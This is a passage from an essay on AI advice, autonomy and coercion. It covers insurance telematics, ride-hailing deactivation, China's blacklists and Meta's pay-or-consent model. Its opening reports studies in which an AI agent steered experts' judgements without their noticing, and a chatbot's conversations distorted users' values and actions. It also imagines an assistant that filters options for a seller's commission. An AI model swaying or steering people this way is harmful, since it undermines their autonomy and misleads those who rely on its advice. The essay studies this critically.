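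The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Of the analysts, 54% recommended expanding the service when the agent favoured it and 36% when the agent opposed it, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But by then the estimate had mostly determined what analysts would recommend. In an exploratory analysis, the coin tosses for the four earlier choices alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

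Afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments when they justified their choices, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. This is weaker evidence of self-deception than it looks, because someone who has to justify a statistical method will naturally talk about the method, and a reason learned from someone else can become one's own. The board is worse off, because it would read the report as an expert's independent judgement and find nothing in the explanations to reveal the agent's influence.

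The design probably exaggerates how readily experts defer. Both options were always defensible, so the analysts lost little by deferring, and they knew statistics but not farming. The trial also had no condition with a human colleague, who might well have had a similar effect by speaking first. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. Still, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), years of research, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI didn't reliably affect how much the analysts deferred.

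Agents with no assigned position have leanings too. KIberblick reports that one such agent picked the same five options in 91% of runs. If a hundred teams use that agent, they may reach the same conclusion and mistake their agreement for confirmation.

The trial also gives some support to the other half of Koralus's dilemma. Eleven further analysts chose to work without AI, and six of them made serious errors, compared with three of the 50 who used it. Those working without AI also took longer, a median of 90 minutes instead of 65. The comparison isn't a fair test because they selected themselves, but a gap that large suggests that refusing the agent's help leads to slower work and more serious errors.

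### How often people overrule an assistant

An override rate is hard to interpret alone, because people should seldom overrule an assistant that gives good advice. Here, a coin toss decided the agent's position, so that position had nothing to do with which option was better. The override rate of only 14% therefore suggests real deference.

Outside experiments, there is more evidence on whether users push back against an assistant's advice than on how often they override it. Anthropic analysed about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for signs that the chatbot might distort people's beliefs, values or actions. Users in these conversations typically asked for a verdict or a script ("what should I do?") and accepted it with little pushback. About 1 in 2,100 conversations had severe potential to distort value judgements, and about 1 in 6,000 had severe potential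 to distort actions. Milder forms appeared in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. An AI model classified the conversations, and the figures measure risk, not confirmed harm.

Users rated the risky conversations higher than average, but ratings fell below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values. Some had sent Claude-drafted messages to relatives or former partners and immediately regretted it. Some of them said "It wasn't me," which is close to what Christman means by feeling alienated from a choice.

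People can't overrule influence they don't notice. The Transmitter describes a study in *Science Advances* in which participants wrote essays on contested issues, such as the death penalty, while software suggested biased ways to complete their sentences. Their attitudes moved towards the position the suggestions favoured, and most didn't notice. Warning them beforehand made no difference.

### When delegating is a way of deciding

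If Lena tells her assistant to find any monthly contract under 15 euros, she is on the safer side of Gal's distinction, and letting it make the remaining choices is an exercise of her autonomy. Delegating is least an exercise of her autonomy when a seller's commission sets the assistant's goal. The assistant's reasons matter as well as its answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) distinguishes advisers that only match the decision a person's values favour from advisers that also match the reasons for it. An assistant that picks the monthly contract because it pays the best commission will pick something else when the commissions change.

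Lena also needs to be able to inspect the filtering, which doesn't require reading code. The mistake would have been clear if the assistant had told her in one line that it left out 22 monthly contracts because it assumed she wanted the lowest price. But the analysts could have asked about the alternatives at any time and often didn't, so being able to look is probably too weak a safeguard for important choices. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could argue for both options or ask for the user's view first. In *AI advice and expert judgment*, Turner (2026) proposes that users give the agent a standing instruction to point out each judgement call and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently.

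Lena's ability to choose without her assistant matters more for some decisions than for others. Relying on a plumber doesn't make anyone less autonomous. She needs enough judgement to tell whether the assistant still serves her interests, and enough knowledge to manage without it. For phone contracts, comparing offers herself occasionally would probably be enough.

Choices about careers and relationships are different, because people partly find out what they value by making them. Someone who asks an assistant whether to leave a partner, and follows the answer, may get good advice but miss the thinking that would have made the decision their own. The Cosmos Institute's objection is most convincing for these choices, where an assistant that asks questions has a clear advantage over one that recommends.

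## When an incentive tied to a service becomes coercion

A company that wants Lena to choose differently can attach a financial incentive to one of her options instead of filtering or reframing them. An insurer might charge her less if she lets a device track her driving, or an employer might pay a bonus to staff who wear a fitness band. She can understand the terms perfectly and still have no real choice about accepting them. Whether the company has coerced her depends on whether it made her a threat or an offer.

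### Threats, offers and the baseline

Most modern work on coercion starts from the philosopher Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969). In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simplified version of his definition, P coerces Q into not doing something if P credibly says that doing it will bring a consequence that makes it less attractive than refraining, and Q refrains partly to avoid that consequence. Whether Q was coerced therefore depends on why Q gave in. Kiener, in *Coercion*, gives the example of a victim who thinks the robber's gun is fake but hands over the money out of pity, which is not coercion on Nozick's account.

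Offers are hard to distinguish from threats because they have the same form. An employer who pays only people who turn up makes staying at home less attractive. A robber who demands "your money or your life" and a company selling a life-saving drug both make a person's survival depend on payment.

Refusing a threat, unlike refusing an offer, leaves a person worse off than the baseline, as Lena would have been if the bank had closed her account. The robber's victim would have walked home with their wallet if the robber had not stopped them, whereas someone who turns down the drug company's offer is no more ill than before.

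Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. In one of his examples, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, since nobody should beat or own the slave at all. In another example, a dealer who normally sells an addict a dose for $20 demands an unpleasant task as well. This is a threat compared with what usually happens, but not compared with what ought to happen, which is that the dealer sells no drugs. Nozick resolved this by using whichever baseline the recipient prefers, so both the slave and the addict face threats.

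Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987), the standard work, relies mainly on a moral baseline, by which a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the person worse off than they ought to be. This usually means that the proposer would violate their rights. Wertheimer added that a threat coerces only if the person has no reasonable choice but to comply. *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), a lecture handout on the book, applies his baselines to a passer-by who will rescue a drowning man for $10,000. The proposal is an offer if the baseline is what would happen without the passer-by, because the man would drown, but it is a threat if the baseline is moral and the passer-by has a duty to rescue him for free.

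### A discount that becomes a penalty

Suppose a driver pays $1,200 a year for car insurance. The insurer then cuts the price to $1,000 for anyone who accepts a device that tracks speed, braking and time of day. A few years later, the insurer charges $1,200 with the device and $1,800 without it.

A driver who refuses the device therefore pays $1,200 at the first stage and $1,800 at the second. We can compare these prices with what the driver used to pay, what the insurer would have charged if it had never introduced tracking, and a fair price, meaning the cost of covering the driver plus a reasonable margin. Suppose that the original $1,200 was $100 above the fair price, and that repair costs later rose enough to raise every premium by half.

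| Baseline | First stage: refusal costs $1,200 | Second stage: refusal costs $1,800 |
|---|---|---|
| Past price | $1,200, so an offer | $1,200, so a threat ($600 worse) |
| Expected price | $1,200, so an offer | $1,800, so an offer |
| Fair price | $1,100, so a threat ($100 worse) | $1,650, so a threat ($150 worse) |

Each baseline gives a different pair of verdicts. The verdicts also depend on facts the driver may not know. If repair costs had pushed premiums up by only a tenth, the expected price at the second stage would be $1,320, and a driver who refused would be $480 worse off.

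The insurer's wording doesn't affect any of this, since $600 off for tracking and $600 extra for refusing are the same sum, but it does affect how people react. Peppet (2011), in *Unraveling Privacy*, describes American customers who sued over fees that rental companies had charged when satellite tracking showed misuse of a car. Peppet thinks they might never have sued if the companies had presented the fees as discounts for good behaviour.

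It also helps to ask what the driver has lost. The political philosopher Hillel Steiner proposed a formula that compares the outcomes of complying, refusing, and never having received the proposal. *Coercive Offers* discusses and criticises this formula. In a threat, no proposal is best and refusing is worst. If the past price shows what would have happened without the proposal, the second stage fits this pattern for anyone who dislikes tracking even slightly. The driver used to pay $1,200 without being tracked, and must now choose between paying $1,200 with a tracker and $1,800 without one. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, makes a similar point about highway robbery. The victim who hands over the money does what he most wants to do in the circumstances, but he doesn't want to have to choose between his money and his life.

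All three baselines have weaknesses. If the baseline is the past price, every price rise counts as a threat, even when a baker charges more because flour has become more expensive. The expected price depends partly on the company's own conduct. Once the insurer has charged $1,800 for a few years, drivers expect it, and the same terms start to look like an offer, much as daily beatings made the slave owner's proposal look generous. The fair price avoids this problem, but people disagree about what is fair.

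Even a threat may not be coercive if the person has a reasonable alternative. If a rival sells insurance without tracking for $1,250, the driver can switch. But if no rival does, and the driver needs the car to get to work, an extra $600 may leave no reasonable choice but to accept tracking, though a richer driver might pay it. Zimmerman admits that nobody can say exactly how much pressure coercion requires, and is unsure whether a proposal such as "Your $199 or I'll throw ink on your $200 white blazer" is coercive.

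### Whether an offer can coerce

Zimmerman's deeper objection is that moral baselines prevent us from using coercion to explain why a practice is wrong. People who call a practice coercive usually mean that it takes away someone's freedom, and give that as a reason it is wrong. But if a proposal coerces only when it violates a right, we have to decide that it is wrong before we can call it coercive. A critic could not then argue that the insurer's terms are unfair because they coerce drivers.

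Defenders of moral baselines reply that these baselines match how people use the word "coercion". As Kiener notes, an employer who says "Sleep with me or I will fire you" seems to coerce, while one who says "Fulfil your duties at work or I will fire you" does not, although the employee would lose the same job in both cases. Opponents offer the counterexample of a police officer who tells a gunman to drop the weapon or be shot. This threat is legitimate but still seems coercive.

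Zimmerman proposes keeping the ordinary course of events as the baseline and accepting that some offers coerce. He counts an offer as coercive if the proposer actively prevents the other person from being in a feasible situation that they would strongly prefer. Suppose a factory owner kidnaps a man, leaves him on an island and the next day offers him a terrible job that will keep him from starving. The owner of the island's other factory, who had nothing to do with the kidnapping, offers him an equally bad job. Zimmerman says that both owners exploit the man, but only the kidnapper coerces him. Similarly, a trader who buys up all the penicillin and charges an outrageous price coerces patients, while one who happens to own the last supply after an accident and charges the same price only exploits them.

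On this view, whether an insurer's tracked policy is a coercive offer depends on why the untracked policy became so expensive. If the insurer bought the last rival that sold affordable cover without a device, the offer is coercive, however attractive it looks beside the untracked policy. It isn't coercive if repair costs raised the price.

The insurer's purpose may matter too. Zimmerman imagines two prosecutors who each charge a suspect with trafficking heroin and offer a plea to a lesser charge. One brings the heroin charge because the evidence supports it, while the other has a weak case and brings it to frighten the suspect into a deal. Zimmerman's intuition is that only the second prosecutor coerces. By the same reasoning, an insurer may coerce untracked drivers if it charges them more to push them into tracking, but not if it does so because they cost more to cover.

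Others think that an offer can coerce even if the proposer had no part in creating the need. The philosopher Joel Feinberg's example is a millionaire who will pay for a child's life-saving treatment only if the mother has sex with him. Feinberg considers this coercive because her only alternative to complying is unacceptable, even though the millionaire did not make the child ill. Zimmerman's account would classify it as exploitation. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* suggests that much of this dispute may be about words, since in Zimmerman's own cases the coercion seems to lie in keeping the person from something better, and the offer merely takes advantage of that. This seems right, and it is useful in practice because it gives an investigator a reason to examine what the company did before it made the offer.

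### How disclosure unravels

The price of refusing can also rise without anyone intending it. Suppose an insurer covers five drivers whose expected claims are $600, $800, $1,000, $1,200 and $1,400 a year. It can't tell them apart, so it charges each the average, $1,000. Then a cheap device becomes available that shows a driver's expected claims exactly. The insurer charges drivers who use the device their own expected claims and charges each of the others the average for that remaining group. For simplicity, assume that the insurer makes no profit and that drivers don't mind the device.

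| Expected costs of drivers in the pool | Pooled price | Who saves money by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| $600, $800, $1,000, $1,200, $1,400 | $1,000 | The $600 and $800 drivers |
| $1,000, $1,200, $1,400 | $1,200 | The $1,000 driver |
| $1,200, $1,400 | $1,300 | The $1,200 driver |
| $1,400 | $1,400 | Nobody |

In the end, only the riskiest driver still refuses the device, so refusing it reveals that driver's risk. That driver pays $1,400 with or without the device.

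Economists call this process unravelling. They developed the theory around 1980, often using the example of a seller with a sealed crate of oranges. A seller with a full crate of a hundred will say so, which makes the buyer suspicious of anyone who stays silent. The seller with ninety-nine then has a reason to speak, and so on down to the seller with one. The American judge Richard Posner saw that the same reasoning applied to personal information, and Peppet argued in 2011 that cheap sensors and digital records were turning unravelling from a theoretical curiosity into a real threat. A company installing iris scanners in León, Mexico, was counting on this effect. One of its executives told a reporter that once masses of people had opted in, opting out "puts more of a flag on you".

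No one issues a threat in the example of the five drivers. The insurer charged each group what it cost, and every driver who disclosed did so to save money. Yet because of what the others revealed, one driver ends up paying $200 more than the original $1,000 and another pays $400 more. According to the abstract of *Unraveling Privacy*, the process turns disclosure from a consensual choice into "a more coerced decision". That describes the pressure well, but most philosophers would hesitate to call it coercion, because they think only people or groups can coerce, and this pressure comes from many separate choices. In terms of autonomy, the last driver is closer to Raz's man in the pit, because ordinary cover without being watched is no longer an option, even though nobody took it away.

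Whether the last driver has a complaint depends on what makes an insurance price fair. If people should pay for their own risk, the other drivers had been subsidising this one by $400, and the device ended that unfair subsidy. But insurance also exists to share risks, and some of the difference may be beyond the driver's control, as when a nurse on night shifts has to drive at hours when accidents are more common.

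Real people also have reasons for secrecy that have nothing to do with being bad drivers. Suppose the $800 driver refuses the device because it would record visits to a clinic. The $600 driver discloses, which raises the pooled price to $1,100, and then the $1,000 driver discloses, which raises it to about $1,133. The process stops there because the $1,200 driver is now better off staying in the pool. The $800 driver's refusal keeps premiums lower for two worse drivers, but costs the $800 driver $333 a year. This works only if the insurer prices the pool by its actual claims. If it assumes that anyone who refuses is the worst kind of driver, it will charge $1,400, and refusing will cost the $800 driver $600 a year.

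Posner recognised this limit. He expected discrediting information to come out unless disclosure had some drawback besides losing the benefit of hiding it, or the evidence was easy to fake. The theory also depends on everybody understanding what silence implies, which many customers may not.

If the insurer that charged $1,800 in the earlier example covered only these five drivers, unravelling could never push its untracked price above $1,400, the cost of the worst driver. The insurer would then have added at least $400, either as profit or as a penalty for refusing tracking. With real figures, a regulator could compare the untracked price with the claims of untracked drivers.

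### What automation adds

People attached conditions to services long before computers. A nineteenth-century landlord could make sobriety a condition of a lease, but he had to find out whether the tenant drank, and evicting him took time and effort.

Sensors remove most of the work of learning how people behave. Peppet explains that insurers and employers used to infer what they wanted to know from rough proxies, such as a person's education or where they lived. A device can report the behaviour itself, continuously and in a form that is hard to fake, which is what unravelling requires. This can also help people. A careful driver whose credit file contains somebody else's debts can use verified records to show an insurer that they drive safely. People may also drive more safely when they know they are being tracked.

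Automation also makes penalties more credible. Nozick's definition of coercion requires a believable threat, and an insurer that said its staff would review every journey would probably be bluffing. Software can review every journey and change the price without anyone at the company making a decision. This leaves less room for someone to be lenient because they know the driver was rushing to a hospital.

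An automated system can also give each customer different terms. It might learn that one driver accepts tracking to avoid a $150 surcharge while another holds out until the surcharge reaches $700, and set each surcharge just high enough to get consent. If no two customers see the same price, they cannot easily tell what is normal, and a driver may not know whether $1,800 is a threat or an offer. Zimmerman's comparison of the two prosecutors is hard to apply here, because no one at the company need have intended to pressure a particular person. As with manipulation, it is more practical to examine what the company set the software to maximise.

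Finally, penalties can be immediate and very small. Suppose the insurer adds $2 to the bill after every trip that begins after midnight. No one would say that $2 coerces a driver into staying at home. But someone who makes 300 such trips a year pays $600, the same as the surcharge for refusing the tracker, and may reorganise their evenings to avoid it. Nozick's definition fits this case badly because it depends on whether a particular threat stopped a particular act. It would be better to ask how the whole system of charges affects how a person can live.

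### Why ordinary prices don't usually coerce

A sceptic can say that all of this is ordinary commerce. Every price puts pressure on people, and an electricity company cuts off customers who don't pay. *Distinguishing appropriate from inappropriate conditions on research participation* (2022) points out that essentially all voluntary agreements come with conditions. If a discount for accepting a tracker coerces drivers, then supermarkets seem to coerce shoppers too.

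One reply is that some goods are necessities. A person in a rural area may need a car to keep a job, and the law may require insurance to drive it, whereas nobody needs a cinema ticket. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that a butcher who raises his prices makes no threat unless he is taking improper advantage of a customer who is in his power. Need is one thing that can put a customer in that position. Critics object that the idea of need is elastic, since greedy people also feel they need things. Serena Olsaretti avoids this difficulty by using an objective list of needs to decide when refusing would leave someone unacceptably badly off. Even so, necessity can't be enough for coercion, since every pharmacist who charges for insulin would then be coercing customers.

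The lack of alternatives also matters. For Joan McGregor, coercion in a market means using superior bargaining power. The weaker party must depend on the stronger one, who must be able to influence whether the weaker party suffers serious harm and must choose to take advantage of this. The only insurer in a region has far more of this power than a supermarket with a competitor across the road. McGregor's account also covers a case that Zimmerman's misses. Suppose every insurer independently adopts tracking because its competitors have. For Zimmerman, none of them coerces the driver, because none has prevented the driver from getting a better policy. Yet the driver is as stuck as if there were only one insurer. McGregor's account would at least let us ask whether an insurer was using the driver's dependence to extract more than it otherwise could.

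The third consideration is whether the condition is related to the service. Paying for electricity is part of buying it. The clearest contrast is blackmail, as when someone in Kiener's example threatens to report another person's crimes unless that person enrols in a medical trial. Reporting crimes and recruiting volunteers are both legitimate, but connecting the two puts improper pressure on the person. Lena's bank does something similar when it threatens to close her account unless she takes a loan. An insurer that asks how fast someone drives is asking about the risk it covers. If it also demanded the driver's contact list, or a promise to use its parent company's bank, it would be using the driver's need for insurance to obtain something unrelated to that risk.

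Data analysis makes this harder to judge, because almost anything about a person may predict something an insurer cares about. If people who shop late at night have slightly more accidents, an insurer can say that grocery receipts are relevant to the price of car insurance. A condition therefore needs a closer connection to the service than a correlation. Speed and braking directly affect the chance of a crash, and a driver can change them without giving up control over the rest of their life. Grocery receipts reveal much more about how a person lives, and shopping at a different time would not make the roads safer.

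## Automated incentives in insurance, platform work and public scoring

Insurers already sell policies like the one in the tracking example. Many American companies cut premiums by as much as 30% or 40% for customers who let them monitor how, when and where they drive, according to Consumers' Checkbook's *Should You Give Up Your Privacy to Save on Auto Insurance*. Similar systems affect what a taxi driver earns, whether a Chinese debtor can board a plane, and what it costs to use Instagram without personalised advertising. Each system measures something about people, uses it to assign them a score or category, and rewards or penalises them accordingly.

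### Insurers that watch people drive

Usage-based car insurance in the United States typically uses a phone app or plug-in device to record speeding, hard braking, late-night trips and, in newer versions, whether the driver is handling a phone. The insurer's software uses these records to set each driver's rate for the next six-month policy. Insurers argue that this matches prices more closely to risk and rewards careful driving.

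Drivers do seem to drive more safely when their insurer monitors them. *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021), published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, summarises a study by the economists Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman of the records of more than a million customers of one large insurer. Customers who accepted monitoring made 30% fewer claims while they were monitored than afterwards. Jin and Vasserman report in *Buying Data from Consumers* that safer drivers were more likely to sign up, but that can't explain the 30% difference, because the comparison follows the same drivers over time. The comparison also suggests that much of the improvement disappeared after monitoring ended.

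*Feedback and Financial Incentives for Reducing Cell Phone Use While Driving* (Delgado, Ebert and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 2,020 customers of the insurer Progressive. Progressive's app already recorded how long they held a phone while driving, typically 216 seconds per hour. For seven weeks, some drivers got weekly messages comparing them with similar drivers, some could earn up to $50 at the end for low phone use, and some got both. Two other groups got the messages and could earn weekly payments, which the app described as money they would lose if they used their phones.

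Neither the messages alone nor the delayed $50 alone made a detectable difference, although the researchers had designed the $50 version to resemble ordinary tracked insurance. The groups that got both messages and money used their phones 15% to 21% less than a control group. A discount that arrives months later may therefore do little unless something reminds drivers of it. The trial can't show what monitoring itself does, because the app monitored the control group too. Only about 12% of the customers Progressive invited took part, so the results may not apply to drivers who would rather be left alone.

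People can accept monitoring and still dislike it. Jin and Vasserman estimated that the average customer would give up $93 to avoid it, perhaps because of privacy concerns or the effort of driving more carefully. A 30% discount on a $1,200 premium is worth $360, so a driver with an average dislike of monitoring would accept it for the discount but would prefer to get the same price without being monitored.

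The programme that Jin and Vasserman studied seems to be at most a hard bargain. The tracking was temporary, and customers who refused it could still buy an ordinary policy. Some British drivers also seem to have had a real choice. *The public health implications of telematic technologies*, a small interview study of people aged 17 to 25, found that those for whom the restrictions would have been burdensome had not taken out tracked policies.

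The terms could become harsher, however. Jin and Vasserman calculated that the insurer could earn more by offering drivers a larger reward for joining and then passing on less of the savings at renewal. They also considered surcharges for drivers who refuse. These could turn the bargain into coercion if the insurer set them to push people into tracking, as in the earlier example.

Tracking can also make it harder for drivers to switch insurers. Only the company that monitored a driver knows that driver's score, so it can charge a safe driver slightly less than its rivals would and still make an unusually large profit. Making insurers share the scores would lower premiums for monitored drivers, but Jin and Vasserman concluded that companies would then invest less in monitoring and that the losses would outweigh the gains. They estimated that the existing programme was worth about $13 per driver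 per year to customers and insurers combined, with about two-thirds of that coming from safer driving.

A driver who thinks the software has made a mistake has limited recourse. Progressive's app let customers correct a misclassified trip, such as one they took as a passenger, but only within five days.

### A driving score that drivers didn't know about

General Motors collected similar data without offering most drivers a clear bargain. In January 2025 the FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, alleged that GM and its subsidiary OnStar had gathered precise locations and driving behaviour from millions of vehicles and sold the data without drivers' consent. It said GM had used a misleading process to enrol drivers in OnStar and a feature called Smart Driver. Engadget's *FTC finalizes GM punishment over driver data sharing scandal* reports that data brokers then sold the information to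 insurers, which raised people's premiums.

GM, which closed Smart Driver in 2024, had presented the programme as a way to encourage safer driving. But a penalty can't encourage people to drive more safely if they don't know it exists. Nor did GM coerce these drivers, since nobody told them they would pay more if they braked hard. The complaint describes deception, followed by a financial loss that drivers had no chance to avoid. This is no less serious than coercion, because a driver who receives a threat can at least decide how to respond.

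The FTC finalised a settlement with GM on 14 January 2026 (MLex, *US FTC finalizes order settling claims that GM, OnStar sold geolocation data*, 2026). For five years, GM may not give location or driving data to consumer reporting agencies, which compile files on people for insurers and lenders. For 20 years, it must get drivers' express consent before collecting or sharing such data, with exceptions such as emergencies, and must let drivers request copies or deletion. After the first five years, GM could therefore supply the agencies again if drivers agreed. How free that choice was would depend on what GM or an insurer charged drivers who refused.

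### Ratings, pay and deactivation on ride-hailing apps

Ride-hailing companies apply automated incentives to drivers who depend on the work for a living. Uber's software matches drivers with passengers in batches, sets a fare before each trip, averages the ratings passengers give and checks for signs of fraud. Ola, a competitor, used a fraud probability score and an earning profile for each driver.

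Drivers from the UK and Portugal went to court in the Netherlands to find out how these systems treated them. They had an early success in 2021, when a court ruled on Ola's automated decisions and wage penalties. Their lawyer, Anton Ekker, told the UK Human Rights Blog (2021) that, to his knowledge, no court had previously found that workers were subject to automated decision-making as European data protection law defines it. That finding gave the drivers the right to demand that a human intervene.

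On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave three further rulings. One concerned drivers whom Uber had accused of fraud and removed from its app, which the company calls deactivation. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber had no personal contact with them, and they lost a significant amount of income. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* adds that three of the four messages didn't specify what the driver had done, and that Uber described its decisions as final.

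Uber argued that human teams review a case once its software flags possible fraud. It also has a legitimate interest in stopping fraud, which costs passengers and honest drivers money. The court found that the human reviewers' role had been little more than symbolic. The other two rulings concerned information about matching, pricing and ratings at Uber, and about scoring and ride allocation at Ola. *Platform worker rights after the Amsterdam Court’s Uber & Ola rulings*, from the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law (IViR), says that the court recognised drivers' right to meaningful information about the logic of these automated decisions.

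*Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), by Eurofound, an EU agency for research on work, notes that the companies could not refuse to explain a decision merely by calling the explanation a trade secret. The drivers had won the right to an explanation, but in October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied with the April decision. It ordered the company to pay €584,000 in penalties, and €4,000 for each further day of delay. Eurofound records no later development in the case.

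Judged against a moral baseline, a warning that drivers will lose their accounts for fraud is no more coercive than an employer's warning that staff must do their jobs, provided drivers know what counts as fraud and can answer an accusation. A driver who doesn't know what triggered an earlier deactivation may decide to accept every ride and avoid anything unusual, including things the company has never forbidden. The warning then affects behavior well beyond fraud, and its defenders can't justify that wider effect as fraud prevention.

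Deductions from pay are easier to classify. Withholding money for work a driver has already done leaves the driver worse off than the usual baselines, unless the deduction is deserved. If the driver also knows about the penalty in advance and has no other source of income, it is fair to say that the company is using the penalty to coerce the driver.

Bonuses are usually offers, because a driver who turns down an extra £3 a trip for working on Friday night still earns what they would have earned anyway. Fares that vary from trip to trip are harder to judge, for the same reason as personalised insurance prices. A driver offered £9 can't tell whether that is the normal fare or a reduced one that the software predicts this driver will accept, which is why the ruling on pricing matters.

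No trial comparable to Progressive's seems to have measured how the threat of deactivation changes drivers' behaviour. The companies could probably estimate this effect from their own records, but the court cases were about access to information and did not determine its size.

### Blacklists and local points in China

Governments also attach automated penalties to conduct, and China's social credit system is the best-known example. It is a collection of separate records, mostly about companies, that courts, ministries and local governments keep. Each company has an 18-digit code that links records such as its licences and fines, and regulators can use these records to decide which companies to inspect more often. The state does not give every citizen a single score, although foreign news reports have often said it does. Some of the confusion comes from Sesame Credit, a commercial rating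 that the payments company Ant introduced in 2015.

For individuals, the most powerful part of China's social credit system is a blacklist that the courts have run since 2013. It mainly lists people who are able to obey a court judgment, usually an order to pay a debt, but refuse to or hide their assets. A person is either on the list or not, so there is no points score. The courts publish the names and share them with railways, airlines and banks. When someone on the list tries to book a flight, the ticketing system matches their identity number to the list and rejects the purchase.

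Debtors on the blacklist can't fly or take the fastest trains. They may not buy property or a car they don't need for work, send their children to expensive private schools, or spend money on luxury hotels, nightclubs or golf. They have difficulty borrowing and can't serve as company directors. Courts can impose the same spending limits on debtors who have failed to pay but are not on the blacklist.

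China's National Public Credit Information Centre reported that by the end of 2018 the courts' restrictions had blocked 17.5 million plane ticket purchases and 5.5 million train ticket purchases. It also said that 3.5 million debtors had met their obligations under pressure from the system. Some of those debtors would have paid anyway, and there was no comparison group, so the figure does not measure the system's effect.

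Paying the debt is the main way off the list. Someone who thinks the listing is a mistake can ask the court to correct it. The court has 15 days to consider the request, and if it refuses, the person has 10 days to appeal to a higher court. On paper, this is more recourse than Uber gave the drivers it deactivated, but people may discover they are on the list only when they try to buy a ticket.

The blacklist is coercive, since it is meant to make life unpleasant enough that people pay. Its defenders say that creditors have won their cases and that debtors who can afford golf can afford to pay their debts. This is a reasonable defence of the limits on luxury spending, which are closely connected to the debt. It is a weaker defence of restricting school fees, which also affects a child who owes nothing, and of publishing names, which punishes people through shame. It fails for people who can't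 pay, because pressure won't produce the money.

Some local governments in China give residents points. In Rongcheng, on the east coast, residents started with 1,000 points, gained more for activities such as volunteering and lost some for offences such as traffic violations. High scorers got small benefits. In late 2020 the central government told local authorities that penalties needed a basis in law, and Rongcheng later made its scheme voluntary. A small reward for volunteering is an offer and hardly threatens anyone's autonomy, but deducting points for lawful conduct would be a greater threat if residents needed the points for public services.

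National policy has not moved towards a universal score. In March 2025, the central authorities issued guidelines that keep the separate records and call for clearer rules on who is blacklisted and how people can restore their records.

### Paying not to be tracked

Other automated incentives reward people for giving up data. In May 2018 the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard* began requiring visitors to pay or accept tracking in order to read its website. Other publishers, including *Der Spiegel* and *Le Monde*, later did the same. If a reader accepts, tracking software records which pages they visit and what they click. Advertisers pay more to reach these readers because they can target them by their apparent interests.

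*Paying for Privacy* (Müller-Tribbensee, Miller and Skiera, 2024) found that traffic did not fall at nine large German publishers after they made readers choose between paying and accepting tracking. Records from one publisher showed that few users paid. The paper estimated that a publisher could earn 16.4% more this way than with an ordinary cookie banner, which lets people refuse tracking for free, because more users would accept tracking. This estimate is the best available indication of how the price changes behaviour. Some people who refuse tracking when refusing is free accept it when they would otherwise have to pay.

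Publishers reply that journalism costs money and that privacy law has made targeted advertising harder to sell. Several national data protection authorities, including those of France and Germany, have signalled that they accept the model if the price is reasonable. But Müller-Tribbensee and colleagues found that publishers charged more to avoid tracking than they earned from advertising to a user who consented. Compared with a fair price, a reader who refuses tracking is therefore paying a premium for privacy, although part of the price sometimes buys extra articles or an ad-free site.

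Poorer readers have less choice. *I will never pay for this* (2025), a study of how people respond to these offers, argues that consent from people who can't afford to pay could be seen as a sign of "economic coercion". That seems too strong for a single news site, because readers can usually find the same news elsewhere. It becomes more plausible as more publishers adopt the model, because readers who can afford one subscription may not be able to afford ten.

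### Meta's offer and the European Commission

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, adopted the same approach in November 2023. Users in the EU could either let the company combine their personal data for advertising or pay €9.99 a month for a version without advertisements. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law for the largest platforms. Munch (2025) explains in *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with the DMA* that Meta should have offered an otherwise equivalent service that used less personal data. The fine covered only March to November 2024, after which Meta changed its offer.

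Meta's main legal argument is that the EU's Court of Justice said in an earlier case that a paid alternative could be compatible with valid consent. Wolters Kluwer's *The DMA's Teeth* notes that Meta's model builds directly on that statement, but criticises the model for treating a fundamental right as something people can sell. In July 2025, Meta asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and *Meta's €200M DMA fine over 'pay or consent'* lists the case as still under appeal.

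Meta predicted in 2023 that less than 1% of users would pay, and it was about right. Meta didn't offer free access with less tracking at the time, so the low figure shows only that users preferred tracking to paying €9.99. *Why is Meta offering cheaper and simpler "pay or consent"*, a commentary that defends the company, goes further and takes the figure as proof that users want personalised advertising to fund social media.

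In November 2024 Meta cut the price and added a free option with less personalised advertisements. Users who chose the free option sometimes had to watch an advertisement before they could continue. The European Commission did not consider the matter settled. In December 2025 its *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) announced that Meta would present a new choice in January. The Commission promised to gather evidence on how many people used it.

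*Users Still Stuck in the Mud*, published in March 2026 by BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, argues that Meta's new version still breaks the law. Users first choose between paying and seeing ads, and only those who choose ads learn that they can have less personalised ones. Those who previously had fully personalised ads are likely to find that option already selected. Meta also warns that choosing less personalised ads may mean ad breaks that pause browsing, but BEUC points out that having less data doesn't require a company to interrupt users. BEUC did welcome the removal of a message that told users they were "all set" after the first choice, because of which most of them probably never reached the second.

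BEUC campaigns against Meta's model and has filed complaints about it, but its description of the ad breaks is hard to dispute because the warning is in Meta's own words. Users can change their choice in the settings, although BEUC found that the option for less personalised ads was harder to find there than the paid one. Otherwise, users have to rely on regulators, and as of March a joint investigation by European consumer authorities had been running for more than two years.

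Whether Meta's first offer was a threat depends heavily on the baseline used for comparison. Facebook had always been free and had always tracked people, so compared with the past, Meta merely added a paid option. But EU law entitles people to a free and equivalent service with less tracking. Compared with that, anyone who refused tracking had to pay for something they were already entitled to or lose the service. The legal baseline is the better one here, because the fact that Meta already tracked people doesn't justify the tracking. Irish regulators had already rejected two of the legal grounds Meta gave for it.

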